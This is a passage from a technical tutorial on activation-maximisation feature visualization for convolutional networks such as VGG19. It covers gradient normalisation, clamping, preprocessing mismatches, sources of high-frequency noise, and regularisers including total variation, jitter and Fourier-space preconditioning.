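Programs measure the size of a gradient in different ways. With *m* for the average entry, the three common measures are

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - m)^2}, \qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad \overline{|g|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |g_i| .$$

All of them leave the direction alone, but a step size chosen for one will not work for another.

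The L2 norm is a sum over all the entries, so it grows with the size of the image. When *m* is close to zero, the norm is √*n* times the standard deviation, and a typical entry after the division is 1/√*n*. Chollet divides by this norm. His images are 180×180 with three colours, so *n* is 97,200 and a typical entry is about 0.0032. This is why his learning rate, the Keras name for the step size, is as high as 10. Each step moves a typical colour value by 0.032, and the loop runs 30 times (a comment in the code says 20), for a total of 0.96. The two programs therefore change their images by nearly the same amount, although their step sizes are 10 and 0.1.

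Doubling the width and height of Chollet's image would halve the change in each value per step, because a step of fixed total length would be spread over four times as many values. To match the 2021 program on its 300×300 image, the learning rate would have to be about 52. The standard deviation and the mean absolute value are averages, so they do not depend on the image size in this way.

*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* divides the gradient by its mean absolute value and uses a step size of 1.5 on the 0–255 scale, so the average movement is exactly 1.5 levels per step. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so it makes little difference which of the two is used. The choice matters more when a few entries are very large. Suppose 99 entries have a size of 0.1, with mixed signs, and one has a size of 10. The standard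 deviation is about 1, so dividing by it leaves the 99 entries near 0.1. The mean absolute value is about 0.2, so dividing by it raises them to 0.5 and the large entry to 50. Most of the image then changes faster, while the value with the large entry jumps straight to its limit.

Unlike the other measures, the standard deviation is zero whenever all the gradient's entries are equal, even if they are not zero. An objective that depends only on the average brightness of the image has such a gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation would fail even though the gradient gives a clear direction to follow. Keras' *conv_filter_visualization.py*, an older script for VGG16 (a sibling of VGG19 with three fewer convolutional layers), avoids this by dividing by the root mean square, which is the standard deviation without the subtraction of *m*.

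The table compares five programs. The totals are for a gradient that keeps the same direction. The second-to-last column gives each total as a share of the range from black to white.

| Program | Divides by | Typical movement per step | Steps | Total | Share of range | Clamps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* | Standard deviation | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 50% | Yes |
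| TensorFlow | Standard deviation | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 50% | Yes |
| Chollet | L2 norm | 0.032 | 30 | 0.96 | 48% | No |
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | Mean absolute value | 1.5 | 10 at each image size | 15 | 6% | Yes |
| solaris33 | Standard deviation | 1 | 20 | 20 | 8% | No |

A small share can be enough. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* repeats its ten steps at four image sizes and starts from a photograph that only needs altering. The code that solaris33 copied starts from almost flat grey and stretches the contrast of the finished image before displaying it.

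### Clamping as projection onto a box

After each step, the 2021 program sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. Geometrically, the allowed images form a box with 270,000 dimensions, and a step may end outside it. Clamping moves the image to the nearest point of the box, the one that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le y_i \le 1 .$$

Each term of the sum involves only one colour value, so the program can treat the values one at a time. The nearest allowed value is the value itself if it is within the limits, and the closer limit otherwise. The whole procedure is called projected gradient ascent. Erhan and colleagues' rescaling to a fixed norm was also a projection, onto a sphere.

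The shape of the allowed region affects the picture. If a filter has three weights, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1, and no bias or rectifier, the gradient of its response equals its weights at every step. With a step size of 0.25, an ascent that starts from zero adds 0.2, 0.1 and −0.025 to the three pixels at each step.

| Steps | Pixels with clamping | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.125 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1, 1, −0.25 | 1.23 |
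| 40 | 1, 1, −1 | 1.30 |

After five steps, the pixel values equal the filter weights multiplied by 1.25. The first pixel then stops at its limit while the others keep changing, so the pixels are no longer proportional to the weights. After 40 steps, all three pixels are at a limit, and the image preserves only the signs of the weights.

A norm limit would keep the filter's proportions in the best input. For a fair comparison with clamping, the limit can be set to √3 ≈ 1.73, the norm of the corner (1, 1, −1). The best input is then (1.54, 0.77, −0.19), with a response of 1.56. This exceeds the corner's 1.30 only because the first pixel can go above 1, which is brighter than white.

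So clamping to a box tends to produce saturated pixels, and more steps produce more of them. The number for VGG19 depends on the channel. As a rough estimate, if the gradient stayed the same for all ten steps and its entries were normally distributed, about 39% of the colour values would finish at one of the two limits. Halving the step size would reduce this to about 20%. The true figures are probably lower, because a changing gradient moves the values less far.

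Clamping also changes the direction of the step, whereas normalising does not. When a value is at its limit and its gradient would push it further out, clamping cancels that part of the step, so only the other values change.

Chollet's program does not clamp during the ascent, so a colour value with three times the typical gradient could reach nearly 3, although photographs only contain values from −1 to 1. After the ascent, the program shifts and rescales the image to a fixed average and contrast, cuts off a 25-pixel border and converts the rest to colours. This avoids saturation, but the displayed picture differs from the input that excited the channel. Every picture also gets the same contrast, so a viewer cannot tell how strong the pattern was.

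### Mismatched preprocessing

A network works as intended only if its input has the same format as its training images. The 2021 program uses VGG19 but converts its image with the function for InceptionV3.

Each network in Keras has its own kind of preprocessing, according to the library's documentation (Keras, 2024). The VGG19 function changes the colour order from red-green-blue to blue-green-red and subtracts each colour's ImageNet average, "without scaling". Its input should have values from 0 to 255, according to TensorFlow's documentation. A programming question, *preprocessing function of inception v3 in keras*, quotes the code for VGG19 and InceptionV3. The VGG19 averages are 103.939 for blue, 116.779 for green and 123.68 for red. The InceptionV3 code keeps the colour order and rescales values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1.

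The mismatch is probably left over from an earlier program. The author adapted the code from a Google notebook on DeepDream, and the function's default layer is "mixed0", which exists in InceptionV3 but not in VGG19. TensorFlow's tutorial uses InceptionV3 with the same preprocessing, which is correct for that network.

What follows is inference from the code and the documentation, not the result of an experiment.

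The contrast is far too low. In VGG19's format, black and white are 255 apart, but in the program's they are only 2 apart, or 0.8% of that. A bright orange with red 255, green 128 and blue 0 shows the effect:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct input for this orange | −103.9 | 11.2 | 131.3 |
| Input from the 2021 program | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Colour that this input represents to VGG19 (0–255) | 104.9 | 116.8 | 122.7 |

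The last row is within one level of the average ImageNet colour, a slightly warm grey, and so is every image the program can produce. VGG19 therefore receives an almost uniform grey image throughout the ascent, and only the final conversion for viewing stretches it to full contrast.

Dividing the input by 127.5 matters mainly because VGG19 has biases, which do not shrink with the input. Without them, every response would also be divided by 127.5, the same rectifiers would be on, and the normalised gradient would be identical. With them, the biases largely determine which rectifiers are on in a nearly flat image. The ascent therefore finds the faint pattern that raises the channel's response most when added to grey, which may differ from the pattern that raises it most at the contrast of a photograph. Max-pooling still reacts to faint patterns, because the four numbers in a pooling square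 are almost equal and a small change can alter which is largest.

Low contrast also makes a channel more likely to stay inactive. All its units away from the border receive nearly the same input, so if the response to grey is negative, it is negative almost everywhere.

The colours are wrong in a more predictable way. Red and blue are swapped in the finished picture because VGG19 treats the first colour value of each pixel as blue, while the plotting library displays it as red. A pattern that is orange to the network appears sky blue, and yellow appears cyan. Green, magenta and grey are unchanged. Reversing the colour order before display would correct this without rerunning the ascent.

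Despite this, the program produces recognisable patterns. Its author compared the picture for channel 4 of block4_conv1 with the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, and judged the two "Not identical, but clearly the same feature". This is only one channel, judged by eye, but it suggests that a faint pattern on grey can have much the same form as a pattern at full contrast, though its colours are less reliable.

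The repair is small. The program can keep its image between −1 and 1, and convert a copy to VGG19's format each time it runs the network:

```
copy      ← 127.5 × (image + 1)
copy      ← copy in blue-green-red order, minus 103.939, 116.779, 123.68
responses ← output of block4_conv1 for the copy
```

Backpropagation passes through these extra lines to the image, so the step size and clamping can stay as they are, and the image displays in the right colours. However, each step now changes the input to VGG19 by about 13 levels instead of 0.1. Many more rectifiers will switch within a single step, so the tutorial's 100 steps of 0.01 will probably suit the repaired program better than ten steps of 0.1. The starting noise also reaches the network at full contrast, which is a reason to start with fainter noise.

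*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* solves the problem by subtracting the averages first and then clamping each colour between minus its average and 255 minus its average, so that the limits still correspond to black and white. The older Keras script for VGG16 has a different mismatch, because it starts from values around 128 and passes them to the network without subtracting anything. VGG16 uses the same preprocessing as VGG19, so an input value of 128 represents 128 levels above the average, and the starting image is nearly white.

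### When the ascent fails

The 2021 program divides by the standard deviation without a safeguard. A silent channel has a gradient of zero, so the program divides zero by zero. The result is "not a number", which spreads to every pixel and which clamping does not remove. TensorFlow's tutorial adds 0.00000001 to the standard deviation, and Keras' *Deep Dream* never divides by less than 0.000001. Either safeguard prevents the error, but the gradient is still zero, so the program returns the starting image unchanged. The script for VGG16 checks for this and skips the channel, with the comment that "some filters get stuck to 0", which suggests that the problem occurred in practice.

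Printing the objective at every step is the easiest way to tell the failures apart. The 2021 program computes the objective but discards it at the end, and its last value is for the image before the final step.

| Failure | Signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | The objective is 0 and then "not a number"; the picture is blank or a single colour | Add a small constant to the divisor; then treat the channel as silent, as in the next row |
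| Unchanged image, silent channel | The objective stays at 0; the picture is the starting noise | Try other starting noise or a photograph; check the preprocessing; use the responses before the rectifier, or a gradient that passes through silent rectifiers |
| Unchanged image, steps too short | The objective is above 0 but hardly rises | Normalise the gradient; if the program divides by the L2 norm, raise the step size for larger images |
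| Saturation | Many colour values are exactly −1 or 1; the picture has harsh, pure colours and flat patches | Use a smaller step size or fewer steps; limit the norm instead of each value |
| Too few steps | The objective is still rising quickly at the last step; speckle from the start covers the pattern | Take more steps; start from fainter noise |
| Steps too long | The objective jumps up and down | Reduce the step size and take more steps |

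## Keeping high-frequency noise out of the image

An ascent can avoid all of these failures and still end in high-frequency noise, like the image that a classifier labelled a bell pepper. According to *Feature Visualization*, careful tuning of the step size does not prevent this. A long run also brings out some of what the channel detects, but fine patterns dominate the image. The ascent produces these patterns because they raise the channel's response, so they are not random noise.

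### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the way max-pooling passes the gradient back through the network. Suppose a gradient of 4 arrives at one output of a 2×2 pooling layer. Max-pooling passes the whole 4 to the largest number in the square and nothing to the other three. Average pooling, which outputs the mean of the square, would pass 1 to each of them. Max-pooling breaks up a smooth gradient into isolated spikes, one per square. The convolutions before it in the network spread the spikes out a little, and then the next pooling layer on the way back to the pixels adds more.

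A convolution that moves more than one pixel at a time has a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at each step, its placements overlap on every second pixel. Those pixels receive gradient from two placements and the pixels between them from one, which leaves a regular grid in the gradient. VGG19's filters move one pixel at a time, so only its pooling layers have this effect.

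*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet50, and found that the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the cause is the network's design, not what it has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the fine detail, and VGG16 gave similar results. The paper used gradients to explain how a network classifies photographs, not to optimise images. But an optimised image is a sum of many gradient steps, so a grid pattern in the gradient is likely to end up in the image too.

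In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) propose another cause of the noise. In the first layer of networks like AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average response of 90 on photographs, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. The second layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it would then send more gradient to fine patterns than to coarse ones. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the larger weights are an assumption.

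The third proposed cause is that the search is free to produce images unlike any photograph. The network is trained only on photographs, which leaves its responses to other images unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two possible results. An ascent that starts from noise can end in a "fooling" image, like the bell pepper one. An ascent that starts from a photograph can end in an adversarial example, such as a school bus altered so slightly that it still looks like a school bus, although the network labels it "ostrich".

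Yosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the abundance of such images to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over small distances. The size of this effect can be roughly calculated for a unit in block4_conv1, which depends on 68×68×3 = 13,872 colour values. If each value has an equally strong effect and moves by one level in the direction that raises the response, the total is 13,872 times a single effect. If each moves by one level in a random direction, most effects cancel, and the typical total is only √13,872 ≈ 118 times a single effect. The same amount of speckle is therefore about 118 times as effective when its signs follow the gradient, and photographs almost never contain that combination of signs by chance.

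The grid in the gradient is well established, and several groups have found that unconstrained ascent produces fine noise, but how much each cause contributes is still unclear. *Feature Visualization* considers pooling and strides an important part of the answer, but says that why "these high frequency patterns form" is not fully understood. It also says only that the patterns appear to be linked to adversarial examples.

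### Where the remedies enter the loop

The simple remedies either change the image after each step or change what the network receives. This version of the loop for VGG19 includes three of them:

```
copy      ← image after a random shift, scaling and rotation
objective ← mean of the channel's responses to the copy
gradient  ← gradient of the objective with respect to the image
gradient  ← gradient / standard deviation of the gradient
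image     ← image + 0.1 × gradient
image     ← 0.9999 × image
image     ← slightly blurred image (every fourth step only)
image     ← image, with every value cut back to between −1 and 1
```

A regulariser can also be a penalty *R*(**x**) that the program subtracts from the objective. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, each step then follows the gradient of the response and moves against the gradient of the penalty:

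$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \epsilon\,\nabla a(\mathbf{x}) - \delta\,\nabla R(\mathbf{x}) .$$

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and δ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct operations on the image are more flexible than penalties, because some operations, such as setting chosen pixels to zero, do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

If the program normalises the gradient, it matters whether it applies the penalty before or after that step. If the penalty is part of the objective before normalisation, its weight has to match the raw size of the channel's gradient, which varies widely between channels. If the program normalises the channel's gradient first and then applies the penalty separately, the same weight can work for many channels.

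### The L2 penalty

The gradient of Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on the squared norm is 2λ**x**, so each step removes a fixed fraction of every colour value. Yosinski and colleagues apply this shrinkage directly, replacing **x** with (1 − θ)**x** after each step, which takes one multiplication per value. Every value shrinks towards zero, so zero has to represent a neutral colour.

If a value's gradient stays the same, the value settles at (1 − θ)/θ times the step length, where growth and shrinkage balance. With steps of 0.1 and θ = 0.3, that is 0.23, less than a quarter of the way from grey to white. With θ = 0.0001, shrinkage removes only about 1% of the value in 100 steps. Too strong a penalty leaves a pale image or none at all. When Yosinski and colleagues raised θ far enough, the optimisation failed.

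The norm penalty limits extreme pixel values, but it does not specifically penalise noise, because randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels would leave its norm unchanged.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) penalised the sixth power of the pixel values instead of the square. Doubling a value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty is small for moderate values and large for extreme ones. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) kept this penalty alongside a hard limit on each pixel, because pixels tended to saturate with the limit alone.

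### Total variation

A penalty that targets noise has to compare neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi's main regulariser, total variation, does this. They introduced it in 2014 for a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a layer's responses to it, and applied it to activation maximisation in 2016. For each colour, the penalty is

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2} .$$

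Each pixel contributes its difference from the pixel to its right and from the one below it. Standard total variation has β = 1. The table gives the penalty for several 4×4 greyscale patches, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Differences across the patch border count as zero.

| Patch | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp vertical edge: every row is 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
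| Soft edge: every row is 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| One white pixel away from the border, the rest black | 3.41 | 4 |
| Checkerboard of 0 and 1 | 18.73 | 24 |
| Faint checkerboard of 0 and 0.2 | 3.75 | 0.96 |

The penalty is much larger for the strong checkerboard than for the edge, as intended. But it is also larger for the sharp edge than for the faint checkerboard, although the edge might belong to a real object and the checkerboard is noise. This happens because the penalty depends only on differences in brightness, which both patterns have.

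The effect on a channel depends on the penalty's weight λ. Take the filter from the striped example, with weights −1 and +1, which detects a step from dark to light. Apply it along the rows of the patch and add up its responses after the rectifier. The sharp edge has a total response of 4 and a penalty of 4 (with β = 1), so its score is 4 − 4λ. Vertical stripes, with every row 0, 1, 0, 1, have a response of 8 and a penalty of 12, so they score 8 − 12λ. Uniform grey scores 0. This gives three cases:

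- Below λ = 0.5, the stripes score highest.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the single edge scores highest, tied with the soft edge.
- Above 1, uniform grey scores highest, and the edge that the filter detects disappears from the image.

A moderate penalty thus also suppresses the repeats that come from averaging over a channel.

The table also shows why Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained isolated spikes with β = 1. They gave two reasons. Total variation depends on the total change in brightness between two points, not on how abrupt it is, so the sharp and soft edges both have a penalty of 4. The penalty is also lowest when the change is concentrated around a small area, like the single white pixel at 3.41. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the images looked washed out, because the penalty for a soft edge is then a third of that for a sharp one. Soft, faded contours are therefore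 the sign of too much regularisation with β = 2, while flat patches and missing detail are the signs with β = 1.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that computing such penalties takes negligible computation compared with backpropagation through the network. With β = 1, the derivative involves a division by zero where neighbouring pixels are equal, so a program needs a small constant there. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used a procedure that needs more computation. After each ascent step, they ran 100 iterations of a separate algorithm to find a nearby image with low total variation. They judged the results slightly better.

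### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues smoothed the image by blurring it, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian curve. For a curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels, a blur multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every *p* pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2} .$$

A single blur with σ = 1 leaves the finest stripes, which repeat every 2 pixels, with 0.7% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 73%, and those that repeat every 32 pixels keep 98%. The losses accumulate, so after ten blurs the 8-pixel stripes have only about 5% of their contrast left, unless the ascent keeps restoring them.

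Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image only every few steps because blurring took more computation than their other regularisers. Repeated small blurs add up to one larger blur, so a blur of σ = 1 every fourth step is roughly equivalent to a blur of σ = 0.5 at every step.

Too much blurring removes sharp edges along with the noise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reports avoiding this by starting with a wide blur, reducing it during the run and also shifting the image randomly. The early blur favours large structures, and the later steps can sharpen them. The results looked as good as those with total variation. *Feature Visualization* mentions the bilateral filter as a partial improvement, since it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

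Some programs blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps moving the image towards them, so *Feature Visualization* questions whether this method is a regulariser. Blurring the gradient amounts to searching in other coordinates, such as spatial frequencies.

Yosinski and colleagues also wanted to remove faint patterns from parts of the image that barely affect the unit's response. One method sets the pixels with the smallest norm across the three colours to zero. The other does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the response. Measuring each contribution exactly would require rerunning the network with each pixel blanked in turn, or 51,529 times for their 227×227 image. They estimated it by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. This takes little extra computation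 because the gradient is already available. When either threshold was too high, the images became harder to interpret.

To find settings that worked well together, they tried 300 random combinations and picked four:

| Shrinkage per step (θ) | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Pixels removed for small norm | Pixels removed for small contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | No blur | – | 20% | 0 |
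| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

Yosinski and colleagues considered the third setting the best. The second, with strong shrinkage and no blur, tended to produce high-frequency patterns, which is consistent with the L2 penalty not singling out noise. They recommend looking at all four images because each brings out different aspects of a unit. They chose the settings by reviewing the images, so the settings favour pictures that a person can recognise. A recognisable picture is therefore weaker evidence about the unit than if they had fixed the settings in advance.

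### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts, known as jitter, in 2015. The program moves the image by a random number of pixels before each step, computes the gradient and takes the step. Mahendran and Vedaldi write this as maximising an average over shifts τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a(\text{shift}(\mathbf{x}, \tau))\right],$$

which the program estimates with one new random shift at each step.

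A small network shows why this works against some kinds of noise. It divides a long row of pixels into pairs and keeps the larger value in each pair. A filter then subtracts each value from the one before it, and a rectifier sets negative results to zero. The mean response depends on whether the row starts at the first or the second pixel of a pair.

| Repeating pattern | Original position | Shifted by one pixel | Average |
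|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two-pixel stripes match the pairs exactly, so pooling gives 1, 0, 1, 0. After a shift of one pixel, every pair contains a 1, so pooling gives 1 everywhere and the response disappears. The three-pixel stripes score lower before the shift but score the same in both positions. Adding shifts would therefore make the ascent favour the wider stripes instead of the narrower ones.

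Random shifts remove patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pooling grid, but they don't remove fine patterns that work at every alignment. In the last row of the table, one white pixel in every four scores 0.50 in both positions, although this pattern is finer than either set of stripes. This is a good reason to combine shifts with some form of smoothing, and *Feature Visualization* reports that the combination is especially effective.

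In VGG19, three pooling steps come before block4_conv1, so an image can align with the grid in 8×8 = 64 ways. A pattern that the channel really detects activates it at nearly all of these alignments, because the same filter applies at every position. Noise that depends on which pixel is largest in each pooling square would have to activate it at all 64. Shifts also move the grid in the gradient, so over many steps its spikes fall on different pixels and partly even out. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly say that jitter counterbalances the loss of resolution in the early layers.

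Rotation and scaling go further, because they move different parts of the image by different amounts. A 5° rotation moves a pixel that is 128 pixels from the centre by about 11 pixels, but hardly moves one near the centre. The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Halfway between a black pixel and a white one, interpolation gives grey, which directly weakens the finest patterns.

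The images in *Feature Visualization* went through the following transformations at every step, in this order:

1. Add 16 pixels of padding, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

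These operations take little compute compared with running the network, but they make the objective harder to monitor. It jumps from step to step even when the step size is right, so only its average over several steps is informative. The operations also lower the response that the ascent can reach, as Linse and colleagues showed in tests with blurring and rotation.

A transformation can be too strong if it changes something the channel depends on. An edge detector responds to a narrow range of angles, so rotating the image by 45° would probably smear or remove the edge. Shifts are also riskier for a single unit than for a channel mean. The two shifts in the list can together move the image by up to 24 pixels, about a third of the width of a receptive field in block4_conv1, and the unit's preferred pattern may spread over that distance.

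Researchers disagree on how much jitter adds. Mahendran and Vedaldi's image for AlexNet's "tree frog" output has larger and crisper structures with jitter than without it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* tested the same combination of jitter and total variation on class outputs, and found total variation alone just as good. Both comparisons rest on visual judgement. The second paper also notes that jitter does not correct unnatural colours or repeated fragments of objects. Nguyen and colleagues point out that all these hand-designed methods make only an image's local statistics more natural, not its overall structure. Image generators trained on photographs address overall structure more directly.

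The simple remedies are still in use. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) report that plain ascent often produces high-frequency artefacts, and they apply Lucent's default transformations, including rotation, scaling and cropping. They visualised directions in a late layer of ResNet50, which are weighted combinations of responses, rather than single channels. Each direction came from a simple classifier trained on example images of a concept such as "car". The optimised image for "car" also appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. They then trained a second classifier on photographs without cars that the first had mistaken for cars. When they removed the second classifier's direction from the first's, the plants and road became much less prominent in the new image.

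## Searching in other image coordinates: Fourier spectra and image generators

The remedies for noise described so far work on an image stored as pixels. A program can also store the image in another form, such as a list of wave strengths, and convert it to pixels each time it runs the network. The search then changes the stored numbers instead of the pixels. The objective is the same, but the finished image usually looks different.

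### How a change of coordinates changes the step

Let **z** hold the numbers that the program adjusts, and let a fixed matrix *A* convert them to pixels, so that **x** = *A***z**. Write **g** for the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to **z** is *A*ᵀ**g**, so one step of ascent adds ε*A*ᵀ**g** to **z**. The image then moves by

$$A(\mathbf{z} + \epsilon A^{\top}\mathbf{g}) - A\mathbf{z} = \epsilon\, A A^{\top}\mathbf{g} .$$

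An ordinary step would have moved it by ε**g**. The new coordinates therefore multiply the pixel gradient by *AA*ᵀ.

For example, suppose the program stores two neighbouring pixels as two numbers, *u* and *v*, where the left pixel is 2*u* + *v* and the right pixel is 2*u* − *v*. Then *u* controls their shared brightness and *v* controls the difference between them.

| Pixel gradient (left, right) | Movement of the image, divided by ε |
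|---|---|
| Both brighter: 1, 1 | 8, 8 |
| Left brighter, right darker: 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Left brighter only: 1, 0 | 5, 3 |

Shared brightness now changes four times as fast as the difference. In the last row, only the left pixel affects the objective, yet the right one brightens too.

Optimisation researchers call this preconditioning. For a small step, the objective rises by ε‖*A*ᵀ**g**‖², which is never negative, so the new direction is still an ascent direction. If *A* is invertible, the search can still reach every image, and the objective peaks at the same images as before. Blurring the gradient is one example. When two blurs are applied in a row, their squared widths add, so blurring the gradient with a width of σ is the same as searching with an *A* that blurs by σ/√2.

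### Fourier coefficients with equal energy

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (the number of cycles across the image), a direction, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Plain gradient ascent gives the same result in these coordinates as in pixels, because the transform only rotates the axes, so *AA*ᵀ is the identity matrix. The result changes only when the program also rescales the coordinates.

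In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. A wave's magnitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. *Feature Visualization* scales the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy. The program multiplies each stored coefficient by a weight *w* of about 1/frequency before converting them to pixels.

In a 256-pixel image, stripes that repeat every 128 pixels have a frequency of 2, and the finest stripes, which repeat every 2 pixels, have a frequency of 128. The weight for the coarse stripes is 64 times as large. Plain ascent applies the weight twice, once in *A* and once in *A*ᵀ, so with equal gradients the coarse stripes grow 64² = 4,096 times as fast. Adam rescales each entry, which cancels one of the two weights and leaves a ratio of about 64.

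The general rule behind the weights is to choose *A* so that *AA*ᵀ = *C*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the pixels in photographs, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. The stored numbers for photographs are then uncorrelated and have equal variance. The image moves along *C***g**, so a gradient on one pixel also changes the pixels that usually vary with it. The Fourier transform is a convenient basis for *A* because the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is about the same everywhere in an image, which makes the Fourier coefficients nearly uncorrelated, so they only need scaling.

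### Decorrelated colours

The transform treats red, green and blue separately, so the correlation between the colours remains. The team behind *Feature Visualization* measured this correlation in the training set and removed it with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a covariance matrix into a triangular matrix *L* and its transpose. Suppose each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. Then

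$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix} = LL^{\top}, \qquad L \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 0.44 & 0\\ 0.9 & 0.21 & 0.38\end{pmatrix} .$$

A gradient of 1 on red alone moves red by 1 and green and blue by 0.9 each, which is almost a pure change in brightness. A gradient of 1 on all three colours moves each by 2.8, while a gradient of 1 on red and −1 on green moves them by only 0.1 and −0.1. Brightness therefore changes 28 times as fast as the contrast between red and green.

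These numbers come from photographs, so muted colours in an optimised image are weak evidence about the channel. A saturated colour is better evidence, because it develops only if the gradient pushes the image towards it over many steps.

With both changes, the loop for VGG19 looks like this:

```
waves     ← w × z
image     ← inverse Fourier transform of waves
image     ← L × the three colour values of each pixel
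image     ← image, squeezed smoothly into the range −1 to 1
objective ← mean of the channel's responses to a transformed copy
z         ← z after one step of Adam
```

The fourth line replaces clamping, because the program now stores **z** and has no pixels to clamp between steps. A sigmoid rescaled to the allowed pixel range would work, and backpropagation can pass through it.

The images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam in these coordinates, with a learning rate of 0.05. For each coefficient, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square. Apart from some small corrections, it moves the coefficient by

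$$0.05 \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} .$$

A coefficient whose gradient keeps the same sign and size moves by 0.05 at every step, or 128 over the whole run. If the sign keeps flipping, *m* stays near zero and the coefficient barely moves. Random shifts often flip the sign for fine waves, because moving the finest stripes by one pixel swaps black and white.

### Does preconditioning only speed up the search?

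Preconditioning leaves the peaks in place, so if the objective had a single peak, both searches would eventually reach it. With several peaks, the new coordinates can change which one the search reaches. Suppose *p* is the strength of a coarse pattern, *q* is the strength of a fine one, and the objective is

$$p^2 + 1.5q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(p^4 + q^4) - 3p^2q^2 .$$

For positive *p* and *q*, the objective has one peak with only the coarse pattern (*p* = 1, objective 0.5) and a higher one with only the fine pattern (*q* ≈ 1.22, objective 1.125). Starting from *p* = *q* = 0.1, ordinary ascent in small steps ends at the fine peak. If *p* changes four times as fast, the ascent ends at the lower, coarse peak.

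Whether this happens in real networks is an open question. *Feature Visualization* gives evidence for both answers. Ordinary ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is very slowly approaching a similar result. But with all the other regularisers switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it selects different peaks. The two methods also need different settings, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

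The answer affects how to interpret the image. If preconditioning only saves time, the finished image depends on the channel and the other regularisers, not on the weights *w*. If it selects among peaks, some of the smoothness comes from the statistics of photographs. Either way, preconditioning rules out no image. The methods that follow restrict the search more tightly, so they cannot produce some images, however strongly the channel would respond to them.

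### Fixing the magnitudes

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that the Fourier method fails on large modern networks. They used it to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem, so a stronger constraint is less necessary for VGG19.

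Their method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as a magnitude *r* and a phase φ. It fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and adjusts only the phases:

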